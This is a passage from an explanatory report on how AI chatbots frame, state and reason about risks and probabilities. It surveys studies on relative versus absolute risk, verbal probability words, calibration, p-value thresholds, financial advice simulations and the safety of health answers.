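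| Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Absolute reduction | People treated for one to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 in 1,000 | 100 in 1,000 | 10 points | 10 |
| 20 in 1,000 | 10 in 1,000 | 1 point | 100 |
| 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 points | 1,000 |

Suppose the treatment also causes an equally serious illness in 5 of every 1,000 people who take it. It is then clearly worth taking in the top row, worth taking in the middle row, and harmful on balance in the bottom row. "Halves the risk" describes all three rows, so nobody can decide from that phrase alone.

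People often base decisions on the relative reduction in risk. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well*, 68% of general practitioners said they would take a drug that halved their risk of cardiovascular death over ten years, but 18% said so when the same effect was described as raising the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. The two questions also differ in another way, since the first describes the risk of dying and the second the chance of staying alive. But reviews summarised in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* also found that relative figures make a treatment seem more effective and make people more likely to choose it. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write patient leaflets, adds that relative figures exaggerate the benefit considerably when the starting risk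 is small.

Stating the starting risk does not fully remove the effect of wording. Physicians in *Communicating clinical trial outcomes* rated a treatment as more effective when they saw the relative reduction in risk, even when they were also given the starting risk.

Zhang and colleagues, Chandramouli and Gernand, and Payne all varied gain and loss wording, but none of them compared relative with absolute risk, so how models respond to "halves the risk" is an open question. A reasoning model given both the starting risk and the relative reduction should have no trouble calculating the absolute reduction. The task is harder when the user has read only the headline, and the model should then ask for the starting risk or estimate it from the user's age and health. Before training, the small models that Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested often failed to notice that a problem left out one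 of the costs, and models may overlook a missing starting risk just as easily.

A user can ask the chatbot how many people out of 1,000 like them would have the illness with the treatment, and how many without it. The answer gives the user both numbers they need to decide, and asking this way makes the model state its reference class, so the user can question that choice.

### Percentages and counts

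*Natural frequencies*, which are counts of people in a group, help with more than treatment effects. *Communicating study results to our patients* describes an experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which only 1 of 24 physicians solved a clinical problem when the information came as probabilities, but 16 of 24 solved it when the information came as natural frequencies.

Counts make the base rate hard to miss. In the earlier screening example, 9 of the 98 people who tested positive were ill, so finding the chance that a person with a positive test is ill takes a single division. With percentages, the reader has to know Bayes' rule and remember that the false-positive rate applies to the much larger group of healthy people.

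Filbry and colleagues found that models with reasoning mode on already come close to the exact answer when the odds are given as percentages, so they have less room to improve with counts than physicians do. Counts may mainly help the user, who can check a sum about 1,000 people without knowing any formula.

### When a change is an error

If the chances and the stakes are the same in two conversations, a model that advises acting in one and holding off in the other has given bad advice in one of them, unless the chance is exactly at the threshold where both choices are equally good. This argument doesn't apply when the two descriptions mean different things, as they sometimes do.

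Payne cites the psychologist David Mandel, who found that the effect in the disease problem largely disappears after allowing for how people interpret the numbers. People may read "200 people are saved" as at least 200, and "400 people die" as at least 400. On that reading, the sure programme is better when its outcome is described as people saved. Chandramouli and Gernand note a similar weakness in their outbreak problem, because one version mentions only the people saved and the other only the people who die.

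A user's wording can also be evidence about the user. Suppose half of users are cautious about money, and that cautious users mention the chance of failure 60% of the time while the others mention it 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a user who writes "there's a 40% chance this won't work" has a 67% chance of being cautious, up from 50%. An adviser could reasonably be a little more cautious with this user, which could change the recommendation in a close case.

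This doesn't excuse most of what Zhang and colleagues found. Their models rated the same investment as riskier when it was described in terms of losses, although the user had already given the chance as a number, which a worried tone doesn't change. A user's caution should affect how much a loss matters to the recommendation, not the estimated chance of the loss. An adviser that guesses at the user's attitude should also say so, so that the user can correct the guess.

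Users often copy the wording of the odds from someone else, as when a patient quotes a leaflet or a job-seeker quotes a recruiter. The wording is then no evidence of the user's attitude, but it may be evidence of the writer's purpose. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* points out that health communicators often present effects in a way that makes small benefits look large. For example, "Screening reduces deaths from breast cancer by 25%" sounds much better than "one fewer death among 1,000 women", though both can describe the same result. An adviser that sees a relative figure with no starting risk should therefore suspect that the starting risk is low and ask what it is.

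A question can also presuppose its own answer. In *FramingQA* (2026), which covers law, medicine, finance and robotics, models gave inconsistent answers about the same facts depending on whether the question named the correct answer or a wrong one. Asking "why is this investment too risky?" goes further than choosing whether to quote the odds as 60% or 40%, because the question already contains a conclusion. A careful adviser would check whether the investment is too risky before explaining why.

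In the job offer, "a 91% chance of ending up 60,000 behind" and "a 9% chance of ending up 840,000 ahead" each describe only half of the bet. A user who mentions only the first has probably told the adviser something about how the loss would feel, but has left out the reason for considering the job. The adviser can state both halves and then ask directly how the user would feel about the loss, because the answer is much better evidence of the user's attitude than the original wording.

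## Putting chances into words for the user

Even when a chatbot has worked out the right chance and recommendation, users may misunderstand the chance, because chatbots mostly express it in words such as "likely" and "rare". A bare percentage avoids that problem but doesn't show how firm the estimate is.

### One word, several meanings

Some probability words have official meanings that few people know. Under European Commission guidance for drug labels, a "rare" side effect affects up to 1 in 1,000 people and a "common" one up to 1 in 10, according to Vanderbilt Health's *AI gets risk wrong in the clinic* (2026). Patients take both words to mean much higher chances. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (2025), Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker compared the official meanings with people's average readings, taken from the systematic review *Imprecision and Preferences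 in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021). In March 2025 they also asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet what percentage each word meant.

| Word | People's average | Drug-label meaning | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 0.01–0.1% | 4.2% |
| Uncommon | 17.6% | 0.1–1% | 11.8% |
| Common | 58.7% | 1–10% | 36.2% |
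| Unlikely | 17.7% | none | 19.2% |
| Possible | 43.3% | none | 30.0% |
| Likely | 71.9% | none | 69.1% |

Suppose a drug leaflet lists nausea as common, and 5% of patients get it. A patient who would accept a risk of up to 15% should take the drug, but all four models interpret "common" as a chance above 15%, from 16.5% for Claude to 65.5% for Gemini. Their answers are reasonable for everyday speech but wrong for a leaflet, so a careful chatbot would ask where the user saw the word.

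People also take the same word to mean a higher chance when the event is frequent or its consequences are severe, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). The same reader may therefore assign different probabilities to a "small chance" of a headache and a "small chance" of paralysis.

Newer models also differ slightly from people when the words have no context. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put numbers on eleven expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but mostly gave them higher numbers. For "likely" and "unlikely", the models' figures were about five percentage points higher on average. Someone who reads "side effects are unlikely" may assume a lower chance than the number the model would give. A five-point difference would change few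 decisions, though, and the human figures come from studies that are decades old.

"Possible" is the word to avoid, because some people take it to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%. The 19 models put it at about 51% on average, compared with 37% for people, but Jackson's four models put it lower than people did. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, also found that models often attach less uncertainty to "possible" than people do. Their remedy is to set each word's value by how often the model is right when it uses that word. If 60% of the answers that a model marks "probably" are right, "probably" counts as about 60% for that model. This helps a company interpret its model's wording, but it doesn't help a user who sees only the word.

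Petridis and colleagues also had models turn a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turn the word back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original by 4.5 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, but Claude Haiku 4.5 missed by 15. Llama 3 8B missed by 27.7, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Users can avoid having to turn the word back into a number by asking for both.

### How firm the number is

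In the job offer, the 9% chance of a payout depends on a guess that the start-up has a 30% chance of a sale. If the chance of a sale could be anywhere from 15% to 45%, the chance of a payout is between 4.5% and 13.5%. Moving has the higher expected value only if the chance of a payout is above 6.7%, which is inside that range. "About 9%" is the best single estimate, but a user given only that figure may think the matter is settled.

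In July 2026, *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil) tested whether models can describe both a chance and its uncertainty. Nine models read simulated output from a prediction program, which gave 100 estimates of the same chance, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. They then chose one of seven labels for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for uncertainty, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". The test used 100 such sets of estimates, combining ten chances, from 5% to 95%, with ten levels of uncertainty. Each set appeared in six contexts: floods, cancer, a severe drug allergy, a bet, restaurant recommendations and hikes to see the northern lights.

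*Calibration* usually means that stated chances, or words for them, match real frequencies. The narrower score used here measures whether a model's stronger labels went with higher numbers, and deducts points for labels the model never used. Consistency is how often a model repeated its label when given the same prompt. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Likelihood calibration | Uncertainty calibration | Likelihood consistency | Uncertainty consistency |
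|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

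Most of the nine models usually gave the same label when asked again, so a user who asks twice and gets the same answer has learned little about whether it is right. Six of the models are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5.4 is the only large commercial one. On average, its likelihood labels were within about 8 percentage points of published expert ranges, while the other models were off by 24 to 41 points. Strong models can probably describe a chance well enough, and Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are newer than GPT-5.4.

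Every model except DeepSeek R1 scored worse on uncertainty than on the central chance, and DeepSeek R1 scored badly on both. All nine used a few moderate labels, such as "somewhat certain", regardless of the data. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues then stated the central chance and the amount of evidence behind it in the prompt, so the models didn't have to calculate either. No model improved, and several small ones did slightly worse, though their scores varied less between contexts. The researchers conclude that the difficulty is in choosing the words.

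The test probably exaggerates the failure, however. For a chance of 55%, the least certain predictions were accurate to within about 7 points and the most certain to within about 1.6 (one standard deviation). "Completely uncertain" describes neither, so a model using the labels sensibly would leave some unused. The test penalizes this heavily, and a model that used only two labels, in perfect order, would score just 0.36. When the researchers measured uncertainty by how widely the estimates spread, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57. That is still far below its score of 0.96 for likelihood, so users are better off asking for a range ("between 5% and 14%") and for the assumption that affects it most.

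### Evidence treated as pass or fail

A model can also leave out uncertainty by reducing evidence to a yes or no. Researchers often summarise a trial with a *p-value*, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatments were equally good. By convention, they call a result "statistically significant" if the p-value is below 0.05.

McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, described a trial in which 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, and varied only the p-value. If nothing else is known about the drugs, the chance that A is better is 1 minus half the p-value. That is 97.55% at 0.049 and 97.45% at 0.051, so a reader should treat the two results as the same. The table shows how many times in 100 runs each model said a patient was more likely to recover on A, and how many times it advised prescribing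 A.

| Model | A more likely, p = 0.049 | A more likely, p = 0.051 | Advises A, p = 0.049 | Advises A, p = 0.051 | Advises A, p = 0.101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 31 | 100 | 99 | 36 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 100 | 7 | 0 |
| o3 Mini | 100 | 0 | 100 | 18 | 0 |

A cautious model could reasonably answer that nobody can tell which drug is better, but then it should give the same answer at a p-value of 0.049. The advice is harder to defend because the question doesn't suggest that A costs more or is less safe. A is therefore the better choice if it has more than a 50% chance of being the better drug, and even at a p-value of 0.101 that chance is about 95%.

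McShane and colleagues also added to the prompt the American Statistical Association's principle that nobody should base a decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. This mostly didn't help and sometimes made the answers worse, though o3 Mini's correct predictions at a p-value of 0.051 rose from 0 to 37. All these models date from early 2025 or before. GPT-4 Turbo's results suggest that, as a precaution, patients could ask a model which treatment it would choose and how confident it is, instead of whether a trial "proved" anything.

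### Fewer numbers for anxious users

Some models are less likely to give a number when the user sounds anxious. Jackson and colleagues wrote patient-style questions, in a calm or anxious tone, asking what a word such as "rare" meant for a mild or serious condition. GPT-4o answered without a number 93.5% of the time, Gemini 2.0 93.0%, Grok 2.0 76.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 30.9%. Anxious wording multiplied the odds of an answer without a number by 4.63, which would take a 50% chance to 82%, and a serious condition multiplied them by 3.25. Claude left out the number for 42.8% of anxious questions, which implies about 19% for calm ones.

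Anxious users also got answers that were 69% longer and slightly easier to read. A longer, gentler reply may comfort someone, but patients in earlier research said they wanted numbers. Numbers are most useful to frightened people who overestimate a small risk.

More recent models still adjust to the user's fears. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* covers questions about a brain aneurysm, a weak spot in an artery that may burst, from patients who feared either a rupture or the treatment. Gemini 3 Pro opened with its recommendation in 30% of replies to patients who feared treatment, but in only 4.5% of replies to those who feared a rupture. GPT-5.4's replies differed much less between the two groups and showed almost no empathy to either. Other evidence suggests that models are becoming less evasive. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) found that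 models departed from US recommendations on preventive care mainly by avoiding definitive statements, and that newer models agreed with the recommendations much more often.

Users may also get few numbers because they ask vague questions. In *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI* (Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues, 2025), 300 members of the public asked ChatGPT, Gemini or Le Chat about breast or prostate cancer screening, typically in seven words. The answers earned only 17% and 13% of the available points on two checklists, which assess, for example, whether a text gives the benefits and harms in numbers. Answers to general questions tend to score low on the second checklist because two-thirds of its points concern one specific test. Briefly reminding people to ask about the consequences of each option improved the answers moderately. But even when the researchers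 wrote detailed prompts, the answers from ChatGPT and Gemini earned less than half the points.

### What people do with the advice

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a company that applies psychology to public policy, ran a trial with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US in August 2025. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes four groups:

- one had no chatbot;
- one could click to consult Gemini 2.5 Flash;
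- one saw the chatbot's advice before answering;
- one used a version that asked questions to encourage reflection and did not give answers.

In one scenario with explicit probabilities, a taxi driver has a reliable app which reports that 15% of drivers arrive late by one route and 11% by the other. The driver takes the second route. Some participants read that the passenger caught the flight, and others that the passenger missed it. The second route is the better choice for the next trip in both cases, but without a chatbot, the share of participants choosing the first route was 32 percentage points higher after the missed flight. Among those who saw the chatbot's advice by default, the gap was 10 points.

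Advice shown by default also reduced the *sunk-cost* effect, in which people stick with a choice because they have already paid for it, from 29 points to 16. It nearly eliminated *anchoring*, the influence of an irrelevant number on an estimate. When people guessed how many babies are born in the US each day, seeing 50,000 instead of 100 beforehand raised the typical guess by about 24,000 without a chatbot and by 2,000 with its advice. Only anchoring fell clearly with the optional chatbot, and none of the three effects fell clearly with the reflective version.

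People tended to follow the advice even when it was poor. In a fourth scenario, BIT offered a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included print. Half the participants also saw a "decoy", print alone at the same price as the bundle. The decoy cut the share choosing the cheap option by about 10 percentage points without a chatbot and about 30 with advice shown. The chatbot identified the decoy but still described the bundle as the most logical choice because it was better than the decoy. When BIT later removed the chatbot and gave participants similar problems, all the groups showed the usual biases to about the same extent, so the advice had not taught people to avoid the mistake.

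These effects are less certain than they look, because 94% of the group without a chatbot finished, compared with 70% of the advice group and 65% of the reflective group. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

Good advice can also get lost when the user has to describe the problem. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 UK adults read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full scenario, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. In conversations with participants, the rate fell to between 66% and 73%, often because people left out symptoms. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, worse than a control group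 that mostly used web searches or their own knowledge.

The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of those were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. It may help for models to say how likely each condition is, though Bean and colleagues did not test this. All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions.

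Few studies have tested whether people understand a risk better after asking a chatbot. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reviews 14 studies of communication with patients, and 11 of them rated the chatbot's text instead of testing its readers. Recent trials measure related outcomes, such as how prepared people feel, but people can feel well informed and still misunderstand a risk. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a trial offered to 5,960 US adults, found that people who used a specialised chatbot felt prepared for a doctor's appointment more often than those who used an ordinary one.

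*Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) measured parents' intentions to vaccinate their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. According to ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), both the chatbot and ordinary public health materials raised intentions among the 1,297 parents, but only the materials still had an effect after 45 days. Neither increased reported vaccinations.

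In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, members of the public who read an AI-written hospital letter typically scored 4 out of 5 for comprehension, while those who read a traditional one typically scored 2. The groups were not randomised, and the letters explained a hospital stay, so the study provides little evidence about whether a reader would understand a 9% chance.

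## Advice on money, health and work when the user gives no numbers

Most of the experiments described so far put the odds in the prompt, but people who ask about their own lives rarely know them. Choukhmane and colleagues reproduce one message from a user who wants to start investing. It gives the user's age (23), income ($30,000) and wish to be "somewhat safe", but no probabilities.

When the user gives no numbers, an adviser can estimate the missing chances or use a rule of thumb. For example, "Keep three to six months' spending in reserve" replaces an estimate of how likely the person is to lose their income. Suppose a teacher has a 1% chance of losing their job each year and a contractor has a 15% chance. Over five years, the chance of losing it at least once is about 5% for the teacher and 56% for the contractor, yet both would keep the same reserve under the rule. The rule is good for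 someone who will never do the calculation, but an adviser who knows the person's job could improve on it.

### How good a model's own numbers are

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models supply missing figures. It uses 178 statistics calculated from public data on pay, company finance and health. Most are averages for narrow groups, such as adults with diabetes who take medication for depression. These averages are unlikely to appear in a model's training data, so the model has to reason from what it knows about similar groups. The researchers compared each model estimate with one calculated from a few real cases in the same group. The table shows how often the estimate from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the actual statistic.

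| Real cases in the comparison | Pay | Company finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 51% | 74% |
| 10 | 22% | 51% | 60% |
| 20 | 13% | 49% | 47% |
| 30 | 9% | 51% | 38% |

Five real salaries usually gave a better estimate of pay than the model's guess, while for health the model was more accurate until the sample reached about 20 people. Across the models tested, an estimate was about as accurate as one based on five real cases, and a model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. The estimates were still useful as a starting point. Updating o4-mini's estimate of pay with five real salaries gave a result closer to the truth than the salaries alone in 71% of cases. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

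A user can combine a model's guess with their own evidence in the same way. Suppose a chatbot guesses that 30% of comparable start-ups find a buyer within four years, and the user treats this as worth five observed firms, of which 1.5 were sold. The user then finds that one of ten similar start-ups was sold. The combined estimate is 2.5 out of 15, or 17%. The start-up job needs about a 22% chance of a sale, equivalent to about a 7% chance of a payout, to have the higher expected value, so 17% is too low. Renda and colleagues did not test start-up sales. The ten firms also have to be a fair sample, and people hear more about start-ups that were sold than about those that weren't.

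A model's probabilities can also be consistent with one another and still be badly wrong. Imannezhad and colleagues tested GPT-5's consistency by asking it for the chances of political events. Its figures for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 100%. It never rated two events happening together as likelier than both of the individual events, but it sometimes made the error of rating the pair as likelier than the less probable event. People in the comparison data were less consistent.

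### Money: following a chatbot for a lifetime

Choukhmane and colleagues have run the fullest test of advice given without odds. They recruited about 1,000 US adults and asked each to write three messages to a chatbot, describing their finances, asking how much to spend over the coming year, and asking how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words and the two questions 27 words each. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who follow the chatbot's advice every year from age 22 to 89. Each simulated year has four steps:

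- The person starts with an age, an income, a job or no job, and some savings.
- The program picks messages by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces any personal figures in them with the simulated person's.
- GPT-5.2 replies in 200 words or fewer, and a smaller model converts the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest.
- Random draws, with odds taken from US data, decide whether the person keeps the job, how their pay changes and what their investments earn.

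The researchers compared the results with what the respondents actually do and with an optimal plan calculated from *life-cycle theory*, the standard economic account of how to spread spending over a lifetime. Gemini 3 Flash's results were similar to GPT-5.2's.

Most people would move closer to the theory by following the advice. A third of respondents own no shares, but more than 99% of the simulated people who followed the advice owned some at some point. These simulated people held about 65% of their savings in shares on average, and less as they got older. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group have under $10,000, while virtually all the simulated people had a substantial reserve by age 30. The replies also raised subjects that respondents had left out. For example, 6% of respondents mentioned keeping money within easy reach, compared with 83% of the replies.

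The size of these gains depends partly on how the smaller model interpreted the advice. In the printed example, GPT-5.2 tells a 22-year-old who earns $29,480 to save 15–30% of their income, adding that even $50–$200 a month is fine. It recommends starting with a $1,000 emergency fund and building it up to three to six months of essential spending. The smaller model took the midpoint of the range, $6,633 a year, and put $5,633 of it into shares. Someone following the same advice could reasonably save $600 that year and buy no shares until the emergency fund was full. GPT-5.2's reply also doesn't estimate the probability that the user will lose their job or that the shares will fall.

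### When income or share prices fall

The advice worked less well when people had bad luck. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income and spending both fell by about half, even though they had savings. In the optimal plan, spending hardly falls because the person draws on those savings. The model's advice included building an emergency fund but, in effect, left out using it.

Missing information may explain part of this. Only 34% of respondents mentioned a dollar amount when they described their finances, and the program could update savings only when a message mentioned them. GPT-5.2 also had no memory of earlier years, so it often couldn't have known that the person had a reserve.

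The researchers tested better questions by replacing people's messages with an "academic" prompt. It listed the person's age, income, account balances, employment status and past earnings, stated assumptions about returns and taxes, and told the model to act as a regulated professional. With this prompt, spending fell less after a job loss and recovered faster. The share of savings rates that were multiples of 10% fell from 31% to 15%, and the model largely stopped applying the popular rule that retirees should withdraw no more than 4% of their savings a year. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra facts from that of the instructions, but a user can easily supply the facts.

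Better prompts didn't change how people following GPT-5.2's advice responded to share prices. Suppose someone holds 60% of their savings in shares, and a good year pushes that to 65%. In the optimal plan, the person sells some shares to return to the target. People following GPT-5.2 reversed none of the increase, whereas real investors reversed about half of it, according to an earlier study that the paper cites. The likely reason is that GPT-5.2's advice is mostly about where to put new savings and includes little about moving existing ones.

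### The attitudes behind the advice

Choukhmane and colleagues also worked out which preferences would make GPT-5.2's advice optimal. The advice fits an extremely patient person, who gives next year's spending about 4% more weight than this year's, so that spending 30 years from now counts more than three times as much as spending today. The researchers suggest that the model may be protecting people from saving too little. With the academic prompt, the implied patience fell to a normal level.

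The implied aversion to risk is 5.2, on a scale where 0 is indifference to risk and 1 describes a person who values every doubling of money equally. Someone at 5.2 would accept about 58,000 a year for certain instead of an even chance of living on 50,000 or 100,000, while someone at 1 would want about 71,000. Economists regard 5.2 as moderate, but if the same attitude applied to the four-year totals in the job offer, moving would need a 54% chance of a payout, compared with 13% for someone at 1 and 7% for someone indifferent to risk. The estimate comes from advice on saving and investing, so it may not describe how GPT-5.2 would advise on a job. Still, a user who asks a short question about investing gets advice that assumes a level of risk aversion without stating it.

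### Who asks changes the answer

The researchers repeated the simulation using only messages from particular groups, with the same random events in each run, so any gap between groups came from the messages and the replies. They summarise the gaps in retirement wealth as 4–5%, though one is slightly larger.

| Messages written by | Compared with | Wealth at age 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
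| Women | Men | $59,890 (4.1%) lower | 3.5 points less in shares |
| People with low financial literacy | People with high financial literacy | $45,878 (4.1%) lower | 2.4 points less in shares |
| People who had never used AI for financial advice | People who had | $99,797 (5.7%) lower | Lower savings |

To separate the effect of what people ask from the effect of how the model treats men and women, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the 83% of messages that didn't mention the writer's gender. The model advised putting 0.92 points less in shares when a woman had written the message, whichever label it carried, and another 0.54 points less when the label was "I am a woman", whoever had written it. So about two-thirds of the gap in these messages comes from what people ask and one-third from how the model treats them. The gap is wider among messages in which people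 state their own gender.

Advice that leads to less wealth isn't always worse. Shares earn more on average because they are riskier, so a woman who follows the advice gives up some expected wealth for steadier returns, and people who save less have more to spend in the meantime. The label effect is harder to defend. GPT-5.2 may be repeating a stereotype, or it may be using gender as a clue to risk tolerance, which applies a group's base rate to an individual. The model could avoid the issue by asking users how they would cope with a loss.

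### One trait outweighs the rest

Choukhmane and colleagues' messages often left out facts that the model needed. In April 2026, Ross and Lo avoided this problem in *One Size Fits None* by giving four OpenAI models full profiles of 1,000 invented clients. Each profile included age, income, savings, debts, dependants, investment timeline and *risk tolerance*, which is how much risk the client claims to accept. The models divided each client's money among 20 products. Ross and Lo made the traits almost unrelated to one another, so that any effect of risk tolerance couldn't simply reflect age or income. They then fitted a simple statistical model to predict the recommendations from the traits, and measured each trait's share of its predictive weight.

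Risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the weight across most models, and income hardly counted. The range hides a clear difference between older and newer models. The figures below are for risk tolerance, without web search:

| Model | Amount in shares | Amount in bonds | Amount in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 39% | 23% |
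| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 52% | below 30% |

For cash, GPT-5.4 sensibly gave most weight to how much money the client could access quickly. It can also be reasonable for one trait to dominate. Whether the client had an education goal largely determined how much went into tax-advantaged accounts, and one of the products was a college savings plan. Ross and Lo don't claim to know the right portfolio for any client, but they argue that no suitable rule would depend almost entirely on one answer, especially one that people change from year to year.

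Such a rule misses how the chance of a loss depends on the client's timeline. Suppose yearly returns on shares are independent, with a continuously compounded average of 5% and a standard deviation of 17%. The chance of ending up with less than the original sum is then about 31% after three years and 5% after 30. Two clients who both call themselves "aggressive" therefore face very different odds if one needs the money for a house in three years and the other can wait 30. A model that gives them similar portfolios has based its advice on how they feel about losses without accounting for how likely a loss is.

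Web search spread the money over more products, but it made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike from client to client. GPT-5.4 Mini also relied more on risk tolerance for shares with search (63%) than without. When search was optional, the model almost never used it. Without search, 89% to 100% of the allocations were multiples of five, a tendency toward round numbers that Choukhmane and colleagues also found.

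Neither study asked a model to estimate any probabilities. The simulation uses realistic odds of unemployment and market falls, so it tests whether the advice suits those odds, but a model could do well by following good rules even if it could not estimate them. All the models in both studies are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

### Health: ranking what matters most

Preventive care, such as stopping smoking or having a scan, helps most when the person is likely to become ill. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 137 US physicians who had answered a survey in 2017. The survey described two patients, each with several risk factors including smoking and obesity, and asked which of a dozen or so services the doctor would discuss in a long visit and in a short one. An earlier team had estimated how many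 years of life each service would add for each patient.

The models ranked the services much as the doctors did, with an average correlation of 0.83. Agreement was 94% on services that nearly all or hardly any doctors would discuss, and 21% on those that divided them. Most of the gap on the divisive services concerned lifestyle. In short visits, 38% of doctors would probably have discussed diet, exercise or weight, compared with 9% of the simulated doctors. The earlier team had concluded that doctors give too little attention to lifestyle, so the models exaggerated an existing weakness.

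Agreement with doctors is a poor measure of quality here. In the short visit with the second patient, GPT-4.1 mini matched the doctors least closely, with a correlation of 0.48, yet the services it chose added the most life, an average of 2.4 years each. But average years per service favors a model that chooses few services. If a model chooses two services that add three years and two years, the average is 2.5. Choosing a third that adds one year lowers the average to 2, although the patient gains more in total.

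The set-up also limits what the result means for patients. The researchers told each model to answer as a particular kind of physician, following the guidelines of May 2017, so a model that neglects exercise may be accurately imitating busy doctors. It might give different advice to a patient who asked it directly and had time to read. When the models revised the doctors' average ratings, the ratings improved modestly for long visits and generally did not improve for short ones.

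No model had to state a risk. The estimates of added years account for each patient's risk, so the study can show whether priorities roughly match the risks, but not whether a model can accurately estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack. The models, which include GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek R1, date from 2025.

### Questions that patients ask

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at figures in *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*. They drew 53 questions on subjects such as survival time and recurrence from sources including search tools, forums and patient communities. In April 2026 they asked five public chatbots each question once, and five health professionals rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

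Of the 265 answers, 64 were judged unsafe: 5 from Gemini, 11 from ChatGPT, 12 from Copilot, 16 from Doubao and 20 from DeepSeek. Only the difference between Gemini and DeepSeek was too large to plausibly be due to chance. Ten of the 64 gave unsupported or inaccurate figures, and 13 were too certain about the outcome. Others ignored the patient's circumstances, exaggerated the role of lifestyle or state of mind, or played down urgent symptoms.

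Questions about survival time, which most obviously call for a number, produced the fewest unsafe answers (13%), while questions about recurrence and spread produced the most (38%). These rates are rough because each comes from only 55 or 60 answers. The definition of "unsafe" was also broad, so an answer could fail for omitting a warning that AI doesn't replace a clinician, even if its figures were right. Raters had no single correct survival figure to compare answers with, because Jiang and colleagues wanted answers that avoided firm predictions for an individual. The study therefore shows that chatbots sometimes give patients bad numbers, but it doesn't measure how far their numbers are from the truth.

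Two studies of newer chatbots suggest that the hardest part is applying general information to one person. *Public-facing health information on achalasia generated by large language models* tested models including ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a disorder that makes swallowing difficult. Its raters found 27 of 240 answers potentially unsafe, and about half of those concerned the choice of treatment. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, 107 of 110 answers to questions about blood-vessel disease and surgery, collected in May 2026, earned the top mark for agreeing with guidelines, but the researchers found the reasoning about individual decisions incomplete. An answer can agree with a guideline and still omit how likely an operation is to help a particular patient.

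*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) includes a sample reply to a user whose aunt has breast cancer. The reply explains that this "may slightly increase your risk" and that most breast cancers are not hereditary. Both points are reasonable, but "slightly" could mean going from 10 women in 1,000 to 11, or from 10 to 15, and someone deciding whether to have genetic counselling needs to know which.

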